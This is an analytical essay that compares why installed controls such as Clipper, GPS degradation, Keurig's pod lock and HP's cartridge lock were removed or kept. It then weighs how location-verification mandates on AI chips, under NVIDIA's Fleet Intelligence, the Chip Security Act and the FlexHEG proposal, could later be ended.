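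Competitors sued over such contracts in 2014. Brown (2026), in *Keurig Must Face Antitrust Claims Over Coffee Pods, Judge Rules*, reports that a federal judge dismissed some claims in September 2026 and let several central ones proceed towards trial. FoodBev Media's *Keurig faces jury trial in long-running coffee pod antitrust case* reports one plaintiff's damages estimate of about $390 million, before any tripling by the court. Keurig denies wrongdoing. The contracts served the same purpose as the scanner, and Keurig signed at least one of them before the scanner went on sale.

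HP has kept the technology that locks some cartridges out of its printers. In 2016 a firmware update blocked some cartridges that had worked until then. HP said it was protecting customers from cartridges with cloned security chips. After complaints, the company offered an optional update that removed the block from the affected models, as Fortune (2016) reported. HP says that regular updates keep the lock effective, and that a refilled cartridge will still work if it has its original HP chip.

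The lock was still in use in 2026. RTM World's *I-ITC Claims HP Firmware Update Disabled Select Cartridges* reports a complaint that an update on January 29 stopped some refurbished cartridges from working in 11 printer models. The complaint comes from a trade group of HP's competitors, but HP itself says it blocks cartridges in this way. The group's director told Ars Technica, as quoted by TechSpot, that no other printer maker uses firmware updates to trigger its lockouts. If she is right, HP has kept this kind of lock even though buyers have been able to avoid it for years by choosing another brand.

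HP had an advantage over Keurig because it can strengthen its lock through the internet whenever someone gets around it. Keurig's scanner was a fixed part that owners soon learned to fool with tricks they found online. When buyers discover the lock may also matter. A coffee drinker could discover it on the first morning, when returning the machine was still easy, but a printer owner may not need new ink for months.

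### Seven candidate conditions

The removals and the pairs suggest seven conditions that might make removal more likely. Each needs a definition strict enough that two people would classify the same case the same way. For a control that stayed, "the decision" means the most recent point for which there is evidence.

| Condition | A control meets it if |
|---|---|
| Cost to the decider | Records from before the decision indicate that ending the control would save or earn money for the government or company able to end it. Money already spent on installation does not count. |
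| Exit | People under the control could lawfully switch to another product of the same kind without it or its effects. |
| Low yield | Records from before the decision indicate that the purpose had gone or that the control was achieving little. |
| Expiry by default | A law or contract set a date on which the authority would end unless someone renewed it. |
| Cheap switch-off | The operator could stop the control on most devices or copies in use, without new hardware and with less than three months' work. |
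| Substitute ready | Before the decision, the same government or company had announced, tested or used another way to serve the purpose. |
| Few devices | Fewer than 100,000 devices or copies contained the part that did the controlling. |

The thirteen cases are ten controls that were removed and three that stayed. They exclude Microsoft's plan for the Xbox One, because the company dropped it before launch, and Section 702, because its future is still undecided. They also exclude Sony BMG's recalled CDs, because the settlement allowed the company to keep copy-protecting its discs. A question mark means the public evidence is inconclusive.

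| Control | Cost to decider | Exit | Low yield | Expiry | Cheap switch-off | Substitute ready | Few devices | Layer ended | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper phones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation; authority in 2015 | Key recovery, later abandoned |
| Fortezza escrow | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | ? | ? | Operation and capability | Unclear |
| Section 215 call records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three, except authority for older cases | Subpoenas and other orders, in part |
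| GPS degradation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Operation; capability in new satellites | Regional denial |
| Pentium III number | ? | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No | Operation, by default; capability in new chips | Nothing at the time |
| NVIDIA mining limit | ? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Operation; capability in new cards | Nothing |
| DRM on music downloads | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | Authority; capability in new songs | DRM on streaming, in part |
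| Ubisoft's constant connection | ? | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Operation | One-time activation |
| SimCity's connection | ? | Yes | ? | No | No | ? | No | Operation, in offline mode | Nothing known |
| Keurig pod lock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Capability in new machines | Exclusive contracts, in part |
| CALEA | No | No | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | None | Not applicable |
| DRM on film | ? | No | ? | ? | No | ? | No | None | Not applicable |
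| HP cartridge lock | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | No | None | Not applicable |

Some of these answers are debatable. GPS users count as having an exit because correction services removed the effect of the deliberate error, but a stricter definition might require a different satellite system. Callers under CALEA count as having no exit because they still need a carrier to reach an ordinary phone number, even though they can use an encrypted app. CALEA counts as having few devices because the FBI's records from 2000 covered about 11,000 switches, although those switches served most of the country.

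Cost to the decider and low yield best separate the removed controls from those that stayed. Both were present for Clipper and Keurig, which were removed, and absent for CALEA and HP, which stayed. For film, it is unclear whether either was present. Exit separates Clipper from CALEA and music from film, but it can't explain why Keurig dropped its lock and HP didn't, because buyers could avoid either one. Cheap switch-off is the worst at separating them. HP could end its lock with a download, as it did on some models in 2016, whereas Keurig could not reach the machines it had already sold.

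The condition that a control expires by default is almost untested. Only the Section 215 system clearly met it, and the NSA had shut that system down a year before the authority expired.

### The arithmetic for two conditions

Two different shares are useful here: how many of the controls with the condition ended, and how many of the removals had the condition.

For exit, nine controls qualify, and eight of them ended.

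- Of the controls with exit, 8 of 9 ended, or 89%.
- Of the removals, 8 of 10 had exit, or 80%.

Of the 13 controls in the table, 10 ended (77%), so the 89% rate among controls whose users had an exit is less striking than it would be alone. A better comparison is with the four controls whose users had no exit, of which two ended (50%). Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, recommends comparing conditional probabilities in this way instead of looking for a condition that is always present. The difference is in the direction we would expect if exit helps bring controls to an end.

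Having few devices gives a different result.

- Of the controls with few devices, 3 of 4 ended, or 75%.
- Of the removals, 3 of 10 had few devices, or 30%.

Six of the eight controls that clearly had many devices ended, which is also 75%. On these figures, the number of devices made no difference. But this result depends on counting devices instead of people. The GPS satellites and the NSA's equipment were few, but they affected millions of people. If the test were fewer than 100,000 people affected, only Clipper would meet it.

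### Why thirteen cases support no statistical claim

The share of controls with exit that ended, 89%, depends on how many survivors are in the table. It would be easy to find more survivors with exit. The iPhone's block on unapproved apps is one, since buyers can choose another phone. Adding seven like it would cut the share from 8 of 9 to 8 of 16, or 50%, without any change in the removals. The 80% would stay the same because it describes only the removals, but for the same reason it can't show that exit causes removal.

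Even a random sample of this size would prove little. If exit had no effect, and nine of the thirteen controls had it by chance, eight or more of those nine would be among the ten removals about 20% of the time. There are seven conditions to try, and if each had an independent 20% chance of fitting that well, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%.

The cases aren't independent. Clipper and Fortezza were parts of one failing policy, used the same escrow agents, and ended within about a year of each other. The controls that stayed were chosen because they resembled particular removed ones, and everyone who classified the cases already knew their outcomes.

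The evidence is also better for controls that ended. When Congress was deciding whether to renew the call-records system, auditors examined what it had produced, and researchers interviewed officials about Clipper because it had failed. Nobody has the same reason to publish evidence that a thriving control achieves little. All six controls with a clear "yes" for low yield ended, but this could be partly due to that difference in evidence. The same applies to cost to the decider, where all six clear cases also ended. The table is a reasonable guide to which conditions to test properly, and it can rule out a claim that a condition is always necessary or always sufficient. Exit, for example, is neither, because the NSA dropped its system without it and HP kept its lock despite it.

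### The case that removal is ordinary

The cases can support the view that installed controls end for ordinary reasons. Governments and companies ended ten of them because the control cost too much, annoyed customers, or no longer did anything useful. NVIDIA lifted its mining limit within weeks of the end of Ethereum mining. Record labels abandoned a policy they had defended for years once they wanted a rival to Apple. If agencies and emergencies end at about 4% a year, we should expect some controls to end too. On this view, the surviving controls are those that still suit whoever could remove them. HP earns money from its lock, and the police use CALEA while carriers pay for much of it.

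The view that controls are removed when incentives change fits every case if the incentives are inferred from whether the control was removed. It can be tested only if someone identifies the incentives beforehand. For example, it implies that HP would abandon its lock if printer sales fell by a quarter and buyers blamed the lock.

CALEA is the hardest case for the idea that a change in incentives is enough to remove a control. Salt Typhoon made the danger of wiretap systems much more visible, and its targets included the men who became president and vice president. This should have started a serious attempt to repeal the requirement, but regulators argued about network security instead. A defender of the idea can answer that the police still wanted the wiretaps and the carriers still had to pay for repairs, so the balance of interests had changed less than it seemed from the headlines. That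 is plausible, but easier to argue in hindsight.

Incentives also seem to end the use of a control more readily than they end the legal authority or technical capability behind it. The administration still wanted the call-records authority after the NSA had stopped using it, and the Defense Department kept the ability to degrade GPS after it stopped doing so.

### The case that most removals were replacements or early retreats

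A sceptic could argue that the same table shows very few clean removals. In six of the ten cases, something else took over at least part of the job (see the last column). One of the six, Clipper, had also reached only a few thousand phones. The original bulk collection of phone records would be a seventh, since Congress replaced it with the narrower call-records system in 2015.

The Pentium III serial number is the best answer to the sceptic. It was in millions of computers, Intel's commercial reasons for introducing it still applied, and nothing replaced it in the next generation of chips. NVIDIA's mining limit and SimCity's online connection requirement were also widespread and had no known successor, but they are weaker examples because Ethereum mining had ended and SimCity had already earned most of what it was likely to earn. The Pentium III is still an imperfect example, because chips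 already sold kept their serial numbers.

The sceptic also counts mild and severe replacements the same way. Removing the original controls left Ubisoft's customers and civilian GPS users much better off, even though Ubisoft still checked for pirated copies and the military could still deny GPS to an enemy. Coffee drinkers gained less from the removal of Keurig's scanner. Their machines would accept any pod, but the contracts made other companies' pods harder to find.

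## Whether controls on AI chips could be removed in the same way

Keurig relied on exclusive contracts after it dropped its scanner, and NVIDIA also uses its terms of sale to control where AI chips go. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. This software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for US government audits. At the time, Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on all exports of advanced AI chips.

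### What exists in December 2026

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a free service with open-source code that also monitors the health of a customer's machines. The service relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that only NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support attestation. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

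Fleet Intelligence resembles the phone-finding feature that NVIDIA has contrasted with a kill switch when a customer chooses to install it. But when a neocloud must run it to buy chips, it is an installed control with a contract as its legal basis.

The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Rehman explains that under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and location checks based on signal timing. One kind would be enough, so the Act would permit a location check on the chip without requiring it.

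Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Exporters would have to report any chip that fails the check and any evidence of tampering. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, those stronger mechanisms might not be required until about the end of 2030.

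None of the clauses Rehman quotes requires a kill switch, and verifying a chip's location doesn't need one. The clauses also don't set an end date for the mandate. The second-year assessment is a kind of review, but its purpose is to find mechanisms to add.

The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version would include the Act and two other bills on chip exports. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures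 for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that his was the last approval needed and that the text was due within days. The Act is therefore likely to become law, though its final wording may differ from the committee's.

A third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), goes much further. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed it in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors how the chip is used and enforces rules. For example, the second processor might limit the size of a training run or prove to an inspector, without revealing a company's data, that the company had followed an agreed procedure. Software updates could change the rules, so governments could install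 the hardware before agreeing on what it should enforce.

### The case for the mandate and the case against it

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point mainly to smuggling, and NVIDIA no longer disputes that it happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In June he had told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled parts were a dead end because they need trusted hardware and continuing support, according to The Next Web (2026). Some buyers take the risk anyway, which Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, attributes to a $2.8 million markup.

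At the same hearing, senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation for smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. Supporters can reasonably answer that a seller who trusts its customer still needs to check where the chips are.

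Verification could also allow wider sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies NVIDIA systems in the region, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now faced new compliance requirements. He said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. If Commerce gave licences more readily to buyers who could prove where their chips were, some buyers would want the control.

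NVIDIA's main objection in 2025 was to backdoors and kill switches. If an outsider can disable a chip, so can any attacker who steals that ability, and NVIDIA compared such features to Clipper. NVIDIA also had sales to protect. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials had questioned the security of its chips after Americans discussed adding backdoors and kill switches to catch smugglers. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any. A foreign customer can't easily confirm such a denial, so talk of a mandate can damage trust before any control is installed.

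Other chip companies opposed the Act too. Rehman assumes that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade group, persuaded legislators to lengthen the deadlines. NVIDIA was less negative in private about whether tracking would work. It told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the legislation, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This weakens any claim that tracking is impossible, but not the objection about trust.

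Security and trust are more serious problems for FlexHEG, because an update could turn a modest rule into a severe one. Petrie and colleagues want an open design that rival governments can inspect, and an update process that needs approval from several parties, so that no single government could impose a rule on everyone. Open code would make hidden functions easier to find, but it would not protect a small country from a harmful rule that all the approving parties wanted.

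### What CSET found about feasibility and cost

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the best independent assessment of location checks, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. CSET compared methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and how easily it can be repeated. It preferred a central system that times signals between chips and trusted servers, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Signal timing should be more cost-effective than inspections as the number of chips grows.

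CSET concluded that the government could deploy such a system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned that location checks have significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News, which relays another outlet's account of CSET's work, signal timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also can't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company could rent one in Malaysia over the internet without moving it.

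Two of CSET's recommendations would make later removal easier, although CSET made them for other reasons. It recommends that the government first let companies try different methods, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. Officials could then drop a poor method before all exporters depended on it. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. If the system ran on separate servers, the operator could switch them off without anyone having to redesign a chip, but as a contractor, it would have a reason to lobby for keeping them on.

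### Who would pay

The removed controls differed most clearly from the others in that they burdened whoever could end them. The Act, at least in the committee's version, would put little burden on Congress, which could end the mandate. Exporters and their customers would carry most of it, as the phone companies came to do under CALEA.

The direct cost per chip may also be too small to provoke opposition. A location system that cost $20 million a year to run and covered a million chips would cost $20 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Delayed shipments, staff time and lost customers would matter more, and these would fall on a few large companies that know how to lobby. In this respect AI chips are more like Clipper than like the excavator lock. But those companies want export licences more than they want to avoid a $20 fee, and they would defend the control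 if it got them the licences.

NVIDIA pays to maintain its own software, Fleet Intelligence, and could save money by stopping. For now it has stronger reasons to continue, because Congress is investigating its sales and the tool is part of NVIDIA's response.

### Whether buyers have anywhere to go

Foreign buyers who distrust American AI chips have far fewer alternatives than those who distrusted the Clipper chip in the 1990s. A small company could write encryption software, but few companies can design a leading AI chip, and even fewer can manufacture one.

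A neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence could buy from AMD or another American designer. It would then avoid NVIDIA's contract but not the Act, which would apply to all covered chips exported from the United States. To avoid both, it would have to buy from a foreign supplier, and Huawei is the main one. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that NVIDIA's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and expected the gap to widen. That estimate is a year old, and McGuire favours strict export controls. Huang, who wants looser ones, has repeatedly called Huawei a formidable competitor. Each man's description supports his policy position, but Huawei's limited output is harder to dismiss.

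Even American chips are scarce. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that demand still exceeds supply and that NVIDIA requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. A seller can set such terms only when its customers have few good alternatives.

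Chinese buyers, who are the most likely to leave over distrust, also matter less to NVIDIA's sales than they once did. NVIDIA made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, but it has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. US software companies in the 1990s feared losing customers they were free to serve, whereas distrust can't cost NVIDIA Blackwell sales to Chinese laboratories that US law already bars from buying the chips.

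The threat that customers will switch to other suppliers is therefore weak in 2026, but it could grow. Customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe are free to buy Chinese chips if those become good enough and Huawei has enough to export. Officials in the 1990s believed the software industry's untested warnings about lost sales, but Congress does not seem to believe similar warnings from the chip industry now.

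### Whether anyone could show that the job was done

NVIDIA's mining limit lost its purpose on a known date, when Ethereum stopped using mining. Controls against chip smuggling have no comparable end date, because people will try to smuggle chips as long as the United States restricts some of them and buyers will pay a large markup for those.

A low yield would also be hard to interpret. Suppose there are a million chips abroad, of which 10,000 have been diverted. The location check flags 80% of the diverted chips and 0.5% of the others. It produces 8,000 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about 62% of alarms are correct. If smuggling then falls by 90%, the same check produces 800 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 14% are correct. An auditor who looked only at the alarms would conclude that the check had become nearly useless, even though it might have caused the fall in smuggling.

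Random inspections offer a better test because they don't depend on the alarms. Rehman argues that the Act's "periodic" audits are too weak, since a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment in or out beforehand. Inspections at short notice would catch more and give an unbiased estimate of how many chips are missing. If inspectors looked for 3,000 randomly chosen chips and found every one, they could be 95% confident that the missing share was below about 0.1% (3/3,000). Out of a million chips, up to about 1,000 could still be missing. The true uncertainty would be larger, because chips sit in clusters and smugglers move whole servers.

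Nobody can prove that chip smuggling has stopped, but a legislature could set a threshold in advance and treat the control's purpose as largely met if smuggling falls below it. The legislature would still have to judge whether smuggling would return if the control were removed.

The call-records system yielded little partly because people communicated in other ways. Location checks could also yield little if more Chinese companies rent chips instead of smuggling them. An audit that found few diverted chips and a lot of foreign rental would be fairly good evidence that the control was aimed at a problem that was no longer the main one.

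### Whether a security agency would accept an end date

Few of the people now pressing for the Act would support an end date. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips are going to China, the door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away". He was talking about exports, not about mandatory technology inside chips, but he seems unlikely to campaign for a sunset clause.

Agencies have accepted the end of a control when they had something else to rely on. The Defense Department agreed to stop degrading GPS once it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region. For AI chips, several other tools already exist, including export licences, inspections and NVIDIA's own checks at customer sites. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department also issued a rule requiring overseas data centres to have a licence to give companies based in China remote access to more than a set amount of computing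 power. These tools overlap with location checks but don't fully replace them. If Commerce came to rely on licences and inspections alone, buyers would no longer face location checks but would still be subject to those other controls.

Congress is more comfortable with time limits on sales bans. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. But that period is a minimum, so unlike a sunset clause, it doesn't limit how long the ban could last.

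An agency that opposed a sunset clause might still accept one to get the law passed, as with Section 215. Opponents of the control risk renewal becoming routine. If a mandate became law through the annual defence bill, Congress could renew it through later defence bills each time it was about to expire, without a separate vote.

### Taking two designs apart

The last two conditions, that a control is easy to switch off and covers few devices, depend on the design. Both designs would cover far too many chips to meet the condition of few devices, since Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000. They differ more in what it would take to end them.

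| Layer | Vendor-run location software | FlexHEG enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | NVIDIA drops the requirement from its contracts; Congress or Commerce ends any mandate | The governments that agreed the rules end the law or treaty |
| Operation | The operator stops its servers and customers stop reporting | The approving parties sign an update that lifts every restriction, and owners install it |
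| Capability | Operators delete location records; the chip's signing key remains until the chip is scrapped | A last update blocks all later ones, or owners replace the chips |

If Fleet Intelligence only sends reports, NVIDIA could shut it down without stopping any chips. The company could do this within days if nobody else required the reports. If the Act were in force, customers would need another approved mechanism before they could stop using Fleet Intelligence.

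The capability would be harder to remove, because attestation has other uses. A cloud customer handling medical records may want proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. NVIDIA would have no reason to remove attestation from its next chips just because Congress was no longer concerned about smuggling. The deliberate GPS error had a similar problem, since it shared a module with a feature that the military wanted to keep. Users could reasonably ask for the location records to be deleted and the servers shut down, and accept that the signing key would stay.

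FlexHEG's weakness is that removing the enclosure by hand could look exactly like tampering. A good enclosure would erase its keys if someone opened it, and might leave the chip unusable, so the original design has to include a way to remove the control.

Suppose five governments control the updates and any change needs four of them. This protects chip owners against a new rule that two governments oppose, but it also lets two governments block the removal of an existing one. If each government independently had a 70% chance of agreeing to end a rule, four or more would agree only 53% of the time. If two votes were enough, the chance would be 97%. Governments don't decide independently, so the real figures would differ, but a lower threshold would still make removal more likely. Designers who want removal to be possible should therefore require fewer votes to loosen a rule than to tighten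 it. This would weaken the agreement, because in this example any two governments could release everyone from it.

A final update could remove the restrictions permanently by also making the processor reject all later updates. With open code and attestation, owners could confirm that their chips were running that version, which would be better evidence of removal than GPS users had. But if the processor rejected updates, no one could fix security flaws in that version, so owners might prefer to keep the update channel open despite the risk that someone would use it to restore the restrictions.

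### What a legislator or designer could create

Legislators can write several of the conditions into a law. A sunset clause is the simplest, but it has to cover the orders and licence terms made under the law as well as the law itself. Otherwise the duty could continue after the end date, as collection under Section 702 has.

The review date should also depend on when the mechanism comes into use. Agencies created since 1946 were most likely to close around their fifth year, when politicians had learned how they performed. Under the Act's slowest timetable, stronger mechanisms would become compulsory around the fourth year, so a review five years after enactment would have at most one year of evidence. It would be better to count from the first large shipment of chips with the mechanism. Commerce could review audits and ordinary software sooner, since they would start sooner.

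A legislature could require a published audit of what the mechanism finds, including how many leads inspectors confirmed and how many they already had from other sources. The second number mattered a great deal in the audit of the call-records system. Neither the company that runs the servers nor the agency whose budget depends on them should do the audit. Some details would have to be kept from smugglers, but totals should be safe to publish.

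Congress could also pay the running costs from an annual appropriation. It would then see the cost every year and could save the government money by ending the control. If Congress paid only for installation, as it did under CALEA, ending the control later would save it nothing. However, annual payments might reduce industry opposition, because companies object less to a control that someone else pays for.

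The most useful thing designers could do is keep the control separate from the chip's other functions. If engineers can leave it out of the next generation without affecting security or performance, ending it takes little effort. Intel could drop its serial number from the Pentium 4 because nothing important relied on it. A law could reinforce this by requiring Commerce to justify the feature again for each new generation, so that it would be left out by default. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so most chips with the control would be retired much sooner after such a change than GPS satellites have been.

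A device could also be designed to lift its own restriction on a set date. Halderman and Felten suggested this for copy protection on CDs, but it is harder for AI chips because a smuggler would benefit from giving the chip a false date. If the chip relied on a clock its owner controlled, the owner could set the clock past the expiry date and lift the restriction immediately. The chip would need a protected clock or signed messages from a trusted server. If it relied on signed messages and the server shut down early, the restriction could become permanent. The designer could prevent this by making the chip unlock after a long period without messages, but a smuggler could then unlock the chip by keeping it disconnected.

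Legislators have little or no control over other conditions. A law cannot create a good rival to NVIDIA's chips, make smuggling unprofitable or end the competition between the United States and China. Limits written into a law may also fail, because a later Congress can delete a sunset clause as easily as it can renew a power, and a government that wants the control will find the money to keep it for another year.

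### What easy removal would cost

If smuggling remains a serious threat, being able to remove the control could be a defect rather than the advantage assumed so far. An administration might trade the control away in talks with China, or a company might lobby successfully for its removal. Faisal reports that NVIDIA, with White House support, got an earlier chip-export measure out of the defence bill last year. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his bill.

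A known end date would also let smugglers keep diverted chips in storage, or leave them in a permitted country, until the checks stopped. The chips would lose value during the wait as better ones appeared, but a two-year-old AI chip is still useful.

Even a short lapse could have lasting effects if the mechanism has to be in place when the chip is exported. Suppose American companies export a million advanced chips a year and each chip lasts five years. If Congress let the mandate lapse for a year and then restored it, about a fifth of the chips abroad would lack the mechanism until they wore out. Software that can be installed later would reduce the problem, but only where owners agreed to install it, and the owners of diverted chips would not.

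Attackers could steal the means of switching off a control. An attacker who obtained the keys for FlexHEG's final update could remove the controls from every chip that accepted it, and the approving governments might be unable to reverse this. Splitting the keys among several parties makes theft harder but also slows legitimate removal.

The GPS compromise was to stop using the control but keep the means of restoring it. A legislator could do the same for location checks by shutting down the servers but leaving attestation in the chips. That would suit a security agency worried about a sudden rise in smuggling, because the checks could be restarted. For the same reason, it would do much less for a foreign buyer worried about American power over its data centre. If Huawei's chips improved, that buyer might switch to them.
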